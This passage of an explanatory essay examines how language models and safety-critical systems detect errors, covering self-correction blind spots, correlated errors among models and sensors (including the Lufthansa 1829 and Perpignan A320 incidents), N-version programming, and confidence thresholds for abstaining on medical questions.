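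In one of Tsui's examples, a user asks a model what 1 + 1 equals. When the user's message also stated that the answer is 3, the model corrected the user. When Tsui put the same statement into the model's own reply and let the model continue from there, it finished the reply without correcting the mistake. Since the model corrected the user, it can't have lacked the knowledge to correct itself.

Tsui measures the difference as

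blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the mistake in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its success rate drops when a mistake is in its own reply instead of the user's message. If the model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the mistake is in the user's message but 20% of the time when it is in its own reply, the blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. A negative blind spot means that the model did better with mistakes in its own replies.

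The models may never have started to check their own replies, which is different from checking them leniently. A user's message calls for a response, while a reply that already contains an answer may end there. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of who made a statement from the effect of where it appears.

Other results from the same study also suggest that the models lacked the habit of checking more than the ability. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the mistake, the blind spot shrank by 89%. A typical example in the texts that developers use to train ordinary assistants contains no words of this kind, while typical examples in two collections of text written by reasoning models contain 30 and 170. Training one small model on 5,306 examples from one of these collections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

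*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that several models, including some not trained in long reasoning, readily corrected errors inserted into their reasoning. The position of the error might explain why these results differ from Tsui's. A model in the middle of a solution still has to write the rest, so it has a chance to correct the error.

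Tsui also took mistakes that models had made by themselves and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so they had been capable of catching at least that many. They missed the rest even when the mistakes appeared to be the user's, most likely because they couldn't recognise them in either position. So for these models, the blind spot probably accounts for only a small share of real uncorrected mistakes.

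### A model's own reasoning and a peer's

Halder, Saji and colleagues (2025) built *RiddleBench*, a collection of puzzles from practice papers for Indian government exams. The solver has to work out, for example, who sits next to whom. The researchers asked the reasoning model QwQ 32B to judge flawed solutions, some its own and some by DeepSeek-R1.

| QwQ's verdict on flawed reasoning | Its own | DeepSeek-R1's |
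|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 17.3% | 44.1% |
| Sound | 67.7% | 45.2% |
| No verdict within the length limit | 14.9% | 10.6% |

Halder and colleagues attribute the gap to a bias in favour of the model's own reasoning. But unlike Tsui, they compared different mistakes. QwQ's flawed solutions presumably come from puzzles it failed to solve, while DeepSeek-R1's include puzzles QwQ can solve. Each model solved about half the collection. Even if QwQ judged both sets of solutions by the same standard, it would probably recognise fewer of its own mistakes, since it is worse at judging puzzles it can't solve. The comparison of Gemma's wrong answers with GPT-4o's had the same weakness.

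A fairer test would use only puzzles that both models got wrong. It would also include sound solutions, because a model that was more likely to reject DeepSeek-R1's work in general would catch more of its mistakes without being better at telling good reasoning from bad.

QwQ changed its verdict in only 4.4% of cases when the researchers asked it to reconsider flawed DeepSeek-R1 solutions that it had judged sound. In about half of the cases, it reached the length limit without giving a verdict.

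### Checking by a related or unrelated model

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, using 37 models and nine sets of tasks. Models checked their own answers, answers from other models in the same family (a series such as Llama 3 or Qwen3), and answers from other families.

Researchers measured how much accuracy would improve if a model kept answering a question until the checker accepted an answer. Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 540 right ones and 200 wrong ones, so about 73% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 13 percentage points. If the checker also accepted 90% of wrong answers, accuracy would stay at 60%.

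Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family and least when a model checked its own answers. The benefit shrank as the solver's and the checker's answers became more alike. Models that were better at solving the tasks accepted more wrong answers from themselves or other models in their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models gain little from checking their finished solutions because they already checked their work while writing them. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that misses a mistake the first time it checks is likely to miss it again.

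Another, simpler reason is that a solver already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points from checking its own answers, and its few remaining mistakes are likely to be difficult ones. A strong model has more room to help when it checks answers from weaker families. The results are therefore good evidence for choosing an unrelated checker, but weaker evidence that models are lenient towards themselves.

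### Training models to check

Developers can also train models to check their work. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three small Qwen2.5 models solve mathematics problems and checked the answers against a key. They rewarded each model for correctly judging whether its own answers were right, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers so that it couldn't succeed by always giving the same verdict. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models only to solve problems.

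The researchers tested all the models on solutions written by another model. In the smallest model, training in checking raised the accuracy of its verdicts from 46% to 62%, while training in solving left it at 46%. In the largest, the two kinds of training raised accuracy from 64% to 70% and 69%. The contrast between learning to solve and learning to check may therefore be weaker in larger models.

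Learning to check also made the models better at solving problems. They received no reward for right answers, but on average they did about as well as the models trained to solve. The largest model used about a quarter as many tokens, perhaps because it spent fewer on checks that had no effect.

But Chen and colleagues discarded every training question on which all of a model's sampled answers were wrong, because the model learns little from such questions. The training therefore leaves out some of the most troublesome errors, the consistent ones that repeated sampling also fails to expose.

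DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, applies a similar idea to written mathematical proofs. DeepSeek first trained a model to grade proofs, using scores from human experts, and added a check that the faults it reported were real. It then trained a second model to write proofs and assess them. This model had tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the grader could easily find faults in them, so DeepSeek rewarded it for reporting faults as well as for writing good proofs. With a large amount of computation for repeated attempts and checks, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students.

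The reward can make a model more honest about faults that it or the grader can recognise. If both mistake an invalid step for a valid one, the model is rewarded for approving it. A proof assistant such as Lean doesn't depend on a trained grader, but someone has to write the proof in a formal language first.

### Numbered steps

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tried to make mistakes easier to locate. Their models write in numbered steps, each containing a single observation, calculation or deduction. If a model judges its answer wrong, it goes through the steps, names the first faulty one, and starts again from the step before it.

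The researchers first told the models which answers were wrong, so the models did not have to notice the errors themselves. The models corrected 34% more of these answers with numbered steps than when they had to quote the faulty passage from continuous text. Restarts early enough that the remaining reasoning contained no mistake were 2.7 times as likely to succeed as restarts that kept the original mistake.

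Three Claude models, not humans, marked the mistakes in this study. All three chose the same step as the first mistake in only 68% of cases, so its exact location is often uncertain.

When the models had to decide for themselves whether an answer was wrong, they flagged 76% of wrong answers but also 25% of right ones. They corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong. If these rates stayed the same, self-correction would lower accuracy for any model that was right more than about 73% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, a model that starts with 500 right would gain 54 and lose about 20, while one that starts with 900 right would gain about 11 and lose 35.

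The models also became worse at recognising right answers as the rounds went on. This is partly expected, because right answers that a model recognises leave the process after the first round, and the model has already rejected the remaining ones at least once.

The team also tried having a model check the facts and calculations behind an answer without seeing the answer itself. This should help if seeing the finished answer sways the model's judgement. The share of wrong answers it caught rose only from 55% to 59%, with no change in false alarms.

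### Whether "wait" marks a real detection

Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with phrases such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate". D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) investigated whether the models have really noticed something at these points. For *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, they collected more than a million model solutions to mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles, and used GPT-4o to identify those in which the model changed its approach partway through.

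Such changes appeared in only about 6% of solutions, and those solutions were usually less accurate. In the main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.6% of the mathematics solutions contained one. Of these, 14% were right, compared with 33% of the rest.

Changing approach may not have caused the errors. Models may change approach more often on hard problems, where they are more likely to fail anyway. When the researchers allowed for differences between problems, the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to 8. The remaining gap could also arise because models change approach more often in attempts that are already going badly.

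This result suggests that a change of approach is a weak internal error signal. We calculate from the figures for the mathematics problems that it appeared in about 3.3% of wrong solutions and 1.2% of right ones. It was nearly three times as common when the model was wrong, but a monitor that relied on it would miss almost 97% of the errors. Changing approach also seldom led the model to the right answer.

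Doubt was more useful in the experiments by von Recum and colleagues. About 15% of sentences in the models' normal reasoning expressed doubt. This share rose sharply after the researchers inserted an error or irrelevant text, then returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in attempts that ended with the right answer.

The doubt was partly a reaction to anything unfamiliar. When the inserted step was correct but another model had written it, one model began, "Wait, actually, that's correct", and carried on. "Wait" marked the start of a check in which the model found no mistake.

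Expressing doubt may also help a model keep checking its work. Rewording the reasoning in a more assertive style, without changing its content, cut the share of doubtful sentences to about 8% and reduced accuracy more consistently than any of the inserted errors did.

An outside prompt to reconsider can help even when a model's own changes of approach do not. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro gave the model every problem again, whether or not its first answer was right, with an added instruction that began with "Wait". Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32% to 41%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. Huang and colleagues had found the opposite, perhaps because this model started with so many wrong answers. The gain was larger when the model's token probabilities indicated more uncertainty, so a program could use that uncertainty to decide when to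 ask for another attempt.

### Contradictions and missing steps

Even recent models are much better at finding some kinds of mistake than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested six models that can process images, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models read arguments about whether the behaviour in illustrated scenes was acceptable. The researchers had altered some of these arguments by adding a contradiction, inventing a detail or leaving out an important step.

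The models caught 70–94% of the contradictions and 50–88% of the invented details, but only 30–68% of the missing steps. Human readers also found missing steps harder to notice, catching 39% of them compared with 69% of the contradictions. A reader has to know what the argument needed to notice a missing step, whereas a contradiction is visible on the page.

Missing steps were also the most common fault in the models' own arguments. The test didn't require the models to check their own work, but a model that omits a step because it does not recognise that the step is needed will probably also fail to detect the omission when it rereads the argument.

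The wording of the request made a large difference. When asked a general question about errors, a model found 31% of the missing steps. When given a description of the possible kinds of error, it found 79%. In both cases it raised false alarms on 20% of sound arguments. When asked specifically about missing steps, it found 90%, but it also raised false alarms on half of the sound arguments. A low score on a self-checking test can therefore result from a request that didn't specify what to look for.

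### Failing to notice and failing to report

A model can also detect a mistake without reporting it to the user. Silver and colleagues found that some corrections were silent, and so were many of the recoveries from inserted errors described in the previous section. The user then sees faulty reasoning and an answer that doesn't follow from it, as in PaLM 2's alphabetical list. A researcher who counted only explicit admissions would conclude that the model had not detected the error.

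Counting only corrected answers can also mislead, because a model may detect and report an error that it can't fix, as Gemma often did.

Asking for a verdict helps to separate these failures. The models in Tsui's experiment often did not flag a mistake in their own replies, but corrected it after a single word was added. QwQ was explicitly asked to judge its reasoning and had enough space to reach a verdict in most cases, but still accepted two-thirds of its flawed solutions as sound. Unless it detected those mistakes and withheld them from its verdict, it missed them, though its hidden states may have contained some trace of them.

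GPT-6 Astra sometimes declined to answer questions on the test of factual knowledge. Declining signals uncertainty, and a model can do it without finding a mistake or being able to produce the right answer.

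## When separate parts agree on a false answer

A model that checks its own answer for mistakes uses the same network that made them. Engineers often avoid this problem with redundancy, in which several separate parts answer the same question and a program compares the results. If the parts disagree, at least one is wrong. Nobody has to supply the right answer, so the disagreement is an internal error signal for the system as a whole. It doesn't show which of two parts is wrong, but a system with three parts can take a majority vote and continue. If all the parts make the same mistake, the comparison doesn't detect it, and two wrong parts can outvote a third that is right.

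### How much a second checker helps

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they always miss the same errors, they jointly miss 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. If the checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

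share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The two checkers above both miss an error with probability 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.3, they both miss 3.7% of errors, nearly four times the 1% for independent checkers. The second checker still catches 63% of the errors that the first one misses.

Correlated misses often come from a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly separate parts fail in the same way. Suppose an aircraft has three sensors, and each fails on one flight in 1,000. If they fail independently, two or more will fail on about three flights in a million. If one flight in 10,000 also meets weather that freezes two sensors at once, double failures become more than 30 times as common, and the weather causes nearly all of them.

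### Lufthansa flight 1829

On 5 November 2014 a Lufthansa Airbus A321 took off from Bilbao with 109 people on board. It had three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that turn with the airflow and measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If this angle gets too large, the wings stall and lose much of their lift. To prevent this, the flight computers lower the nose when the measured angle passes a limit.

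About eight minutes after take-off, sensor 1 froze, and sensor 2 froze about a minute later. The interim report by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU (2015), makes it possible to follow what the computers did:

1. They compared each sensor's reading with the average of all three, and would have rejected any that differed from it by more than a set threshold. At first none did.
2. As long as the computers have rejected neither sensor 1 nor sensor 2, they use only those two to calculate the angle. The result stayed at about 4.5°.
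3. The protection's limit falls as the aircraft flies faster relative to the speed of sound. By 8:03 it was 4.2°, below the frozen reading.
4. While the autopilot is on, the protection starts only 1° above the limit. The co-pilot saw something odd on the speed display and switched the autopilot off, so the protection started immediately and lowered the nose.
5. A lower nose should have reduced the measured angle and ended the manoeuvre. But the frozen sensors still gave 4.5°, so the computers kept the nose going down. The aircraft sped up, which lowered the limit further.

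The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The co-pilot pulled the control stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the descent continued. The captain then took over, pulled the stick fully back, and levelled off about 4,000 feet below where the dive had begun.

Pulling the stick fully back commands the largest angle the protection allows. When the dive began, this limit was 5.8°, above the frozen reading, so the computers could raise the nose. But the limit also falls as the aircraft speeds up. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015), a safety directive from the European aviation regulator, warns that in the worst case even holding the stick fully back can't stop the nose from dropping.

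About a minute after the dive began, the computers rejected sensor 3, the only one that still worked. To see why, suppose that sensors 1 and 2 both read 4.4° and sensor 3 correctly reads 1.4°. The average is 3.4°. The two wrong readings differ from it by 1° and the correct one by 2°, so a threshold of 1.5° rejects the correct one. When two of three readings are the same, the third always differs from the average by twice as much as they do.

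This vote removed the only correct reading, and the aircraft's fault system displayed a message naming sensor 3. The vote did not cause the dive, because the computers were not using sensor 3 to calculate the angle anyway.

### What the crew could work out

The computers could detect one sensor that differed from the other two, but not two wrong sensors that agreed. The unchanging readings were also a clue, because a working vane is unlikely to stay at exactly the same angle for several minutes in a climbing, turning aircraft, and two are even less likely to. The computers evidently had no check that acted on this.

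The pilots had information from other sources. They could feel that the aircraft did not respond normally to the stick. They also looked up the speed expected for their engine power and nose position, and confirmed that the displayed airspeed was right. That made an imminent stall unlikely.

The fault message about sensor 3 misled people at first. Technicians on the ground suggested that the crew read out the angles and, if necessary, switch off the unit connected to sensor 3. The crew did so, but nothing changed, because the computers had already rejected sensor 3. After looking at the three readings, the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen and be reporting too high an angle. They had the same three numbers as the computers, but the crew had also told them that someone had to pull on the stick constantly, which was a good reason to doubt the two sensors that agreed.

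At 8:59, after pulling on the stick for almost an hour, the pilots switched off the unit for sensor 2. Sensor 3 had already been rejected, so only sensor 1 was left, and the system changed to a mode without the protection. Sensor 1 was still frozen, but the aircraft now flew normally.

In December 2014, EASA made a similar step the official emergency procedure. Crews were to switch off two of the three units to stop the computers from applying the protection. EASA had already warned in *AD 2014-0103* (2014) that two or three sensors blocked at the same angle could trigger the protection.

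All three sensors on the Lufthansa aircraft were of the same type. The 2015 directive states that this type appears more vulnerable to adverse weather than a newer one made by Thales. It ordered airlines to replace sensors 1 and 2 with the newer type but let them keep the old type in the standby position. Some aircraft then had both types, but the two sensors that the computers normally use were still of the same type, so a weakness in the Thales design could block both.

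Another remedy was to look for the evidence of blocked sensors that the computers had missed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required new software that was better at detecting blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. However, FlightGlobal reports that similar software on the larger Airbus A330 failed to detect some blockages, and that Airbus then improved it again.

### The crash off Perpignan

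Six years before the Lufthansa incident, sensors 1 and 2 froze on another Airbus, with the opposite effect. XL Airways Germany flight 888T, on 27 November 2008, was a check flight before the airline returned a leased A320 to Air New Zealand. In *Hands across the sea*, David and Sartorius (2011) describe the investigation by their agency, the French BEA. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed the aircraft without covering its sensors. Water got into sensors 1 and 2 and froze at cruising altitude.

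The sensors stopped within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2° and 3.8°, both normal angles for cruising flight. According to the BEA's final report, which the pilot James Albright quotes, the monitoring system did not warn the crew, because the sensors had stopped at about the same time and angle.

About 40 minutes later, the crew let the aircraft slow down at about 3,000 feet to demonstrate the stall protection. They waited for it to start, but it never did. The real angle rose until the aircraft was close to stalling, while the computers still had the frozen cruising angle. The display was also wrong, because the speeds it showed for the protection to act fell in proportion to the aircraft's own speed, so the aircraft could never slow down enough to reach them.

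Sensor 3 was still working and triggered a stall warning at 99 knots. The captain increased thrust and tried to lower the nose, but the automatic trim had moved the horizontal tail surface to its full nose-up position, and he lost control. The recordings ended 62 seconds after the first warning. All seven people on board died.

The crew could have learned earlier that something was wrong. One computer calculated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another from its take-off weight and the fuel burned. The results disagreed, and a display showed "CHECK GW", for gross weight. No one noticed the message, which did not mention the sensors. The programme for the flight also listed minimum speeds for the test.

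The frozen sensors were only part of the cause. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* reports that the BEA also cited the improvised demonstration and the crew's failure to take the listed speeds into account. The Airbus manual specifies about 14,000 feet for the test, which would have left much more room to recover.

In both cases, comparing two sensors of the same kind did not reveal the error, but comparing them with a different kind of measurement did. The Lufthansa pilots used speed, power and nose position, and the A320's computers used fuel and take-off weight. The A320's comparison didn't help only because nobody acted on the result.

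### Programs that fail together

Sensors can break down at different times, but a programming mistake is present in every copy of a program, so running three copies doesn't help. In N-version programming, different people therefore write separate programs from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions, and each went through a million tests, as the engineer Jack Ganssle notes. A later paper on the experiment, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), describes the individual versions as extremely reliable. But two or more versions failed on the same input substantially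 more often than would be expected if their failures were independent.

Separately written programs can fail together more often than independent failures would, even if the programmers never communicate. Suppose that 1% of inputs are difficult, that each program fails on a random 10% of the difficult ones, and that none fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. But they both fail on 10% × 10% = 1% of the difficult inputs, or one input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. The only reason for the difference is that the same inputs are difficult for both programs.

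Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the particular problem that the programmers solved. They had refuted the assumption that failures are independent, but they hadn't shown that extra versions are useless. In the example above, a second program still exposes 90% of the first one's failures. According to a lecture slide from the University of Washington's *Probably not*, extra versions may add to reliability, but they don't multiply it.

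Two programs that fail on the same input may give different wrong outputs. In a vote among three programs, this leaves no majority, which raises an alarm. The failures are dangerous when the wrong outputs match, because the wrong answer then wins the vote.

For the most critical systems, the dispute is hard to settle by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at extremely low failure rates. If a system fails on average once in a billion hours, for example, testers should expect to need more than 100,000 years of operation to see one failure.

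*Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that interest in N-version programming has revived because language models can now write extra versions of a program cheaply. If one model writes all the versions, though, they may share errors caused by the model's misconceptions as well as by the difficulty of the task.

### Errors that language models share

Different companies' models also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). One of their data sets contains 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

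Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. If two models answer a question correctly but the key is wrong, the test records a shared error. This would affect accurate models most, because they make fewer real errors, so it could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. It is unlikely to explain why errors overlap so much among weaker models.

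The overlap was even larger on the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and the paper infers from this that the models collectively "know" the answer. That figure is weak evidence, because if the questions have four options, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. The comparison between the majority vote and the best model is more informative, but users can benefit from it only if they know in advance which model is best.

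Different language models also make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a range of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. Part of the models' correlation may come from events that nobody could have predicted. If three forecasters give every yes-or-no event a 50% chance, their errors are identical, even if 50% is the best possible forecast. The difference between the models' correlation and the human range is therefore better evidence of shared thinking than the 0.77 alone, provided the human forecasters faced similar questions.

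### Using one model to check another

When one model grades another's answers, a mistake they share counts as correct. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, with its answers as the key for grading the others. The judge scored less accurate models too high because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had missed.

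More judges may add less than their number suggests. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models carries only about two votes' worth of independent information. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If every pair of n votes has the correlation ρ, the votes are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine votes are worth two if ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1/0.44, or about 2.3 votes.

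Gorbett and colleagues also ran their own experiments, in which pairs drawn from 15 open models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, judged the same claims. Up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. Half of all the claims tested were false because the tests used pairs of opposite claims, so the figure should be lower where most claims are true.

Opposite claims can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. One pair consists of "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If two models both accept both sentences, they have both accepted a false one. Suppose they both accept the false sentence in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. Checking for contradictions then proves that the models share at least 6 errors. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false sentence and rejects the true one, so its answers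 are consistent and the check doesn't detect the shared error.

When probes read the models' hidden states, their errors were at least as strongly correlated between the two models as the errors in the written answers. The share of false claims that both models accepted still fell, from 13.3% with written answers to 9.1% with probes, because the probes were more accurate.

### How much difference diversity makes

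Lu and colleagues found that models from a different family make better checkers, but Gorbett and colleagues found a smaller benefit. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, this share was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (8.4%).

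The formula for two checkers helps explain this. Suppose both accept 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but one checker accepts only 10% of false claims, the share falls to 6.3%. An accurate checker from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family. The two studies also used different tasks, since the models in Lu and colleagues' study checked complete solutions instead of short claims.

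Gorbett and colleagues then trained a detector to find the false claims among those that both models had accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar kinds of claim but only 0.64–0.66 on new ones. Hidden states therefore contain some information about whether a claim both models accept is false, but a detector trained on one kind of claim may be of little use on another.

Comparing the parts' answers cannot expose an error that every part makes in the same way, however many parts there are. The rate of agreement also cannot show how many such errors remain, because parts that always give the same wrong answer agree as often as parts that are always right. Estimating the correlation between their errors requires cases with known answers, and those cases may not resemble the ones that matter most.

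Redundancy can be useful even when the parts aren't independent. When two models in the study by Kim and colleagues both got a four-option question wrong, they still chose different answers about 40% of the time. They also disagreed whenever only one of them was wrong. Two proof checkers accepted the same false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, but the second one caught most of the later bugs. A second model's hidden states also helped to expose errors that the first model repeats.

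A second part is less useful as a check the more it shares with the first. Two sensors of the same type have the same design and are exposed to the same weather, and two language models may share much of their training text. A program that runs a calculation, or a person who looks up the original document, shares less with a model than another model does. On the A320 off Perpignan, the weight calculated from fuel consumption did not depend on the frozen vanes, so it could conflict with their readings.

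## Decisions in safety-critical settings

The A320 that crashed off Perpignan had displayed a message caused by its frozen sensors, but nobody acted on it. Even a good warning prevents harm only if it changes what the system or its operators do next. Most internal error signals are uncertain, so designers have to decide how strong a signal must be before the system stops.

### When to act

The decision depends on the chance of error and on two costs. Let p be the chance that a conclusion is wrong, C the cost of acting on a wrong conclusion, and A the cost of abstaining, such as delay or a specialist's time. If acting on a right conclusion costs nothing, acting costs p × C on average, so the system should act only if

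p × C < A

Suppose a program approves prescriptions, and a wrong approval is 1,000 times as bad as asking a pharmacist to look. The program should then approve a prescription only if its confidence exceeds 99.9%. If a wrong approval were only four times as bad, the threshold would be 75%.

The pharmacist can also make mistakes. If a review costs D in time and the pharmacist gets a share h of the reviewed cases wrong, the full cost of abstaining is

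A = D + h × C

With D = 1, C = 1,000 and h = 1%, abstaining has an expected loss of 11, so the program should act whenever its own chance of error is below 1.1%. The stricter limit of 0.1% applies only if the pharmacist almost never errs. In some situations, every way of abstaining has a high expected loss. For example, a car travelling at 45 mph can't wait for someone who needs ten seconds to understand what is happening.

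The rule also requires a reliable estimate of p, and small values of p take many cases to confirm. A program that errs once in 1,000 cases would get through 3,000 without an error about 5% of the time. Testers therefore need roughly 3,000 error-free cases to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, or about 4,700 cases if they find one error. The answer key must also be more accurate than the program. Ravikumar cites an audit that found mistakes in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular test of language models, which is too many to confirm an error rate of 0.1%.

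### What a weak check is worth

A weak check may help only a little, as Gemma's judgements of its own trivia answers show. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so accuracy rose only from 75.5% for all answers to about 82% for the accepted ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it rejected 93, and about 84% of those rejections were correct, but it still accepted 167 wrong answers.

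Suppose a program used these verdicts to decide when to hand a question to a person who always answers correctly. The table compares three policies over 1,000 questions and counts each handover as 1.

| Cost of one error | Act on every answer | Act only on accepted answers | Hand over everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 245 | 260 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 735 | 594 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2,450 | 1,763 | 1,000 |
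| 1,000 | 245,000 | 167,093 | 1,000 |

Using the check is the best policy only if an error is between about 1.2 and 5.4 times as bad as a handover. Below that range, it is better to tolerate the errors. Above it, an accepted answer is still too likely to be wrong, so the person should answer every question.

If nobody can take over every case, the check still removes about a third of the errors with 93 handovers. But an operator who treats acceptance as proof that an answer is safe could be worse off than an operator with no check.

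For the prescription program, a check would need to ensure that 99.9% of the answers it accepts are right. If it still accepted 98% of the right answers, it could accept only about 0.3% of the wrong ones, whereas Gemma accepts 68%.

### Thresholds on medical questions

The simplest way to abstain is to set a threshold and withhold every answer whose confidence falls below it. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this would work for nine language models on 2,522 US medical licensing exam questions. The study recorded each model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100, and the probability of the token for its chosen option.

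All nine models typically stated a confidence above 80, whether they were right or wrong. Across the models, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones ranged from about 0.5 to 0.7 for stated confidence and from 0.7 to 0.87 for token probability. GPT-4o, which answered 89% of the questions correctly, had the highest AUROC on both measures. The following figures apply the paper's error rates for GPT-4o to 1,000 questions.

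| Signal | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 587 | 29 | 303 | 81 |
| Token probability | 703 | 14 | 187 | 96 |

Token probability is better in every column. Using it to withhold 28% of all answers leaves about 98% of the rest correct. At a 2% error rate, acting is justified if an error is less than about 50 times as harmful as a deferral, a threshold well below 1,000.

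These figures are also slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold using the same questions they tested it on. For GPT-4o, the chosen threshold on token probability rounds to 100%, so there was almost no room to raise it. The 14 wrong answers that remained had about the same confidence scores as the right ones. A threshold catches this kind of error only if it is so high that the system stops answering.

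The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six mostly newer models on 100 questions in each of 20 medical specialties. GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 91.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best calibrated, with an average gap of 6 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy. Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration.

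Calibration also varied by specialty. Averaged over the six models, the calibration gap was 4.1 points for questions about skin and 14.1 points for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. A single confidence threshold based on the overall results would therefore let through more errors in preventive medicine than expected. With only 100 questions per specialty, chance could explain part of the difference. Boie and colleagues did not measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so their results can't show how many errors a threshold would catch.

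When models interpret images, their stated confidence can be useless for detecting errors. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (2026) tested three models from 2024 on X-rays of children's wrists. Gemini 1.5 Pro stated 90% confidence for 99.4% of the images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average confidence was 79.0% when it was right and 79.2% when it was wrong, and GPT-4o was more confident when it was wrong.

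A model can also decline to answer on its own, without a separate program that applies a threshold. In *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?*, an article on the work of Andrea Sikora, a pharmacist at the University of Colorado, DeBonis reports that language models don't do this by default but that interventions can help. Training models to reason may make them worse at abstaining. Ravikumar cites a finding by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues that such training reduced this ability by 24% on average. Designers also have to separate abstentions caused by doubt from refusals caused by a policy, such as a ban on discussing drug doses, because a policy refusal contains no information about whether the answer would have been wrong.

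### Rejecting an unreadable image

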